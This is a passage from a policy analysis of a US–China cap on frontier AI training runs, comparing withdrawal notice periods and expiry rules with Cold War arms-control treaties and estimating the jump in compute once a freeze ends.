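Either side could withdraw from the Interim Agreement on six months' notice. In that time the Soviet Union, building at its earlier pace, could have added about 100 ICBMs, or 6 per cent of its total. Neither side could have transformed the nuclear balance before the other responded.

Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to match the largest permitted training run and start building a data centre for them. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the limit by the time the rival was ready.

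Four months' notice is short but not unusual. It falls at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements, and New START required three months. The 12 months' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft would give the remaining members longer to respond, but a government that saw a rival about to overtake it might well break the agreement before the year was up.

The four-month notice period Finke calculated would protect the country that leaves better than the countries that stay. If the freeze limits training runs but not data centres, the departing country may already have the chips it needs. It could prepare during the notice period and start a huge training run as soon as it ended. A rule allowing new chips only as replacements for retired ones would make the notice period more useful to the other countries.

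### Two years later, with no treaty ready

Suppose the United States and China cap training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, and the term ends before they agree on a treaty. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, so the United States would be much better placed to start larger runs. The two countries' bargaining power would depend on the agreement's expiry terms.

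| Rule | The day after the term ends | Who gains bargaining power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic lapse | Both countries can train models of any size | The country readier to race, probably the United States |
| Automatic continuation | The cap stays until a country gives notice | The country more content with the cap, probably China |
| Vote to renew | The cap ends unless both governments have approved an extension | Whoever wants the extension less |
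| Parallel declarations | The cap stays, but either country can drop it at once | The country that can start a large run faster |
| Stepwise rise | The cap stays until developers meet a safety condition, then rises | Whoever decides that they have met it |

If the freeze lapsed automatically, China would have more to lose as the date approached, so the United States could demand more for a new deal. This advantage would shrink if American officials feared what their own companies might build. Companies would also gain, because they could plan for a known date.

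If the freeze instead continued automatically, China could delay the treaty talks without losing the equal cap, while the United States would have to withdraw openly and take the blame. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar rule. It would continue past about 14 years unless a member gave two years' notice to end it, which required no reason. Japan eventually gave notice.

If the freeze needs a vote to renew, each government has a veto, and the one that cares less about the freeze can demand concessions for its approval. The United States and Russia agreed to extend New START only weeks before it was due to expire. If Congress also had to vote, a few undecided senators could attach demands, much as Senator Henry Jackson did in 1972. American negotiators could use those demands to press China for stronger inspections. But Congress took more than three months to approve the Interim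 Agreement, so it would have to start considering a renewal well before the deadline.

Parallel declarations, like those of September 1977, would be the quickest way to extend an expiring freeze, but they would suit AI poorly. Each superpower could still watch the other's silos by satellite after the Interim Agreement expired. Inspectors need permission to enter data centres, and that permission would expire with an AI agreement unless the declarations renewed it. A country could also withdraw its declaration and begin a large training run the same day.

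Raising the cap in steps, as developers meet a safety condition, best fits the purpose of a freeze. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits, which Larsen and colleagues discuss, would work similarly. Governments would bargain mostly over who judges whether developers have met the condition. A government that wanted to keep the cap could refuse to accept that developers had met the condition, and one that opposed the cap could press for lenient judges.

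Any numerical risk limit would also need to be set with care, because small monthly risks add up. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to create less than 1 per cent existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for two years could create a total risk of about 21 per cent.

Automatic continuation, with a right to leave on four months' notice, seems the safest choice for a short freeze. Missing a deadline would not start a race, and inspectors could stay in place. China might still stall, but the United States could credibly threaten to leave the freeze itself, whereas in 1972 it threatened to leave a separate treaty. If the two governments agreed on safety conditions during the two years, they could then switch to raising the limit in steps.

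### Would AI jump ahead when the freeze ended?

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust. For example, companies might have built up chips and ideas during the halt that they could suddenly use when it ended.

Chips are the bigger worry. If companies' computing power grew four- to fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for training runs, the first run after a two-year freeze could be 16 to 25 times the size of the cap. That increase equals about 0.5 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, roughly what the freeze had held back, so the 11 months gained would disappear as soon as the run finished.

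The build-up could even start before a ban. According to *The Closing Window*, governments that expect one might stockpile chips to secure an unmonitored supply.

Companies might add fewer chips if they could not use them for larger training runs, but they would still need chips to serve customers, and they could switch many of those to training once the cap ended. The expiry of the Interim Agreement in 1977 is only weak evidence about what would happen when an AI freeze ended. Soviet and American missile forces did not grow suddenly, but both governments kept to the old limits, and new silos would have taken years to dig.

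Unused research is probably a smaller problem, since developers could use most new methods immediately in runs below the cap. But if all training stopped, every improvement found during the halt would have to wait until it ended. This is one reason *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting training continue and instead delaying the use of new models inside the company. The delay would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

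The exception is methods that work well only in very large runs. Progress would be slower under the cap if it depends heavily on these methods, but the jump could be larger once the cap ended. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against such a slowdown.

Governments could prevent most of the jump by raising the cap gradually. If the cap rose four- to fivefold each year after the freeze, training runs would grow at their old rate but stay two years behind where they would have been. Companies with spare chips would have a strong incentive to exceed the cap, so inspectors would have to keep working while it was rising.
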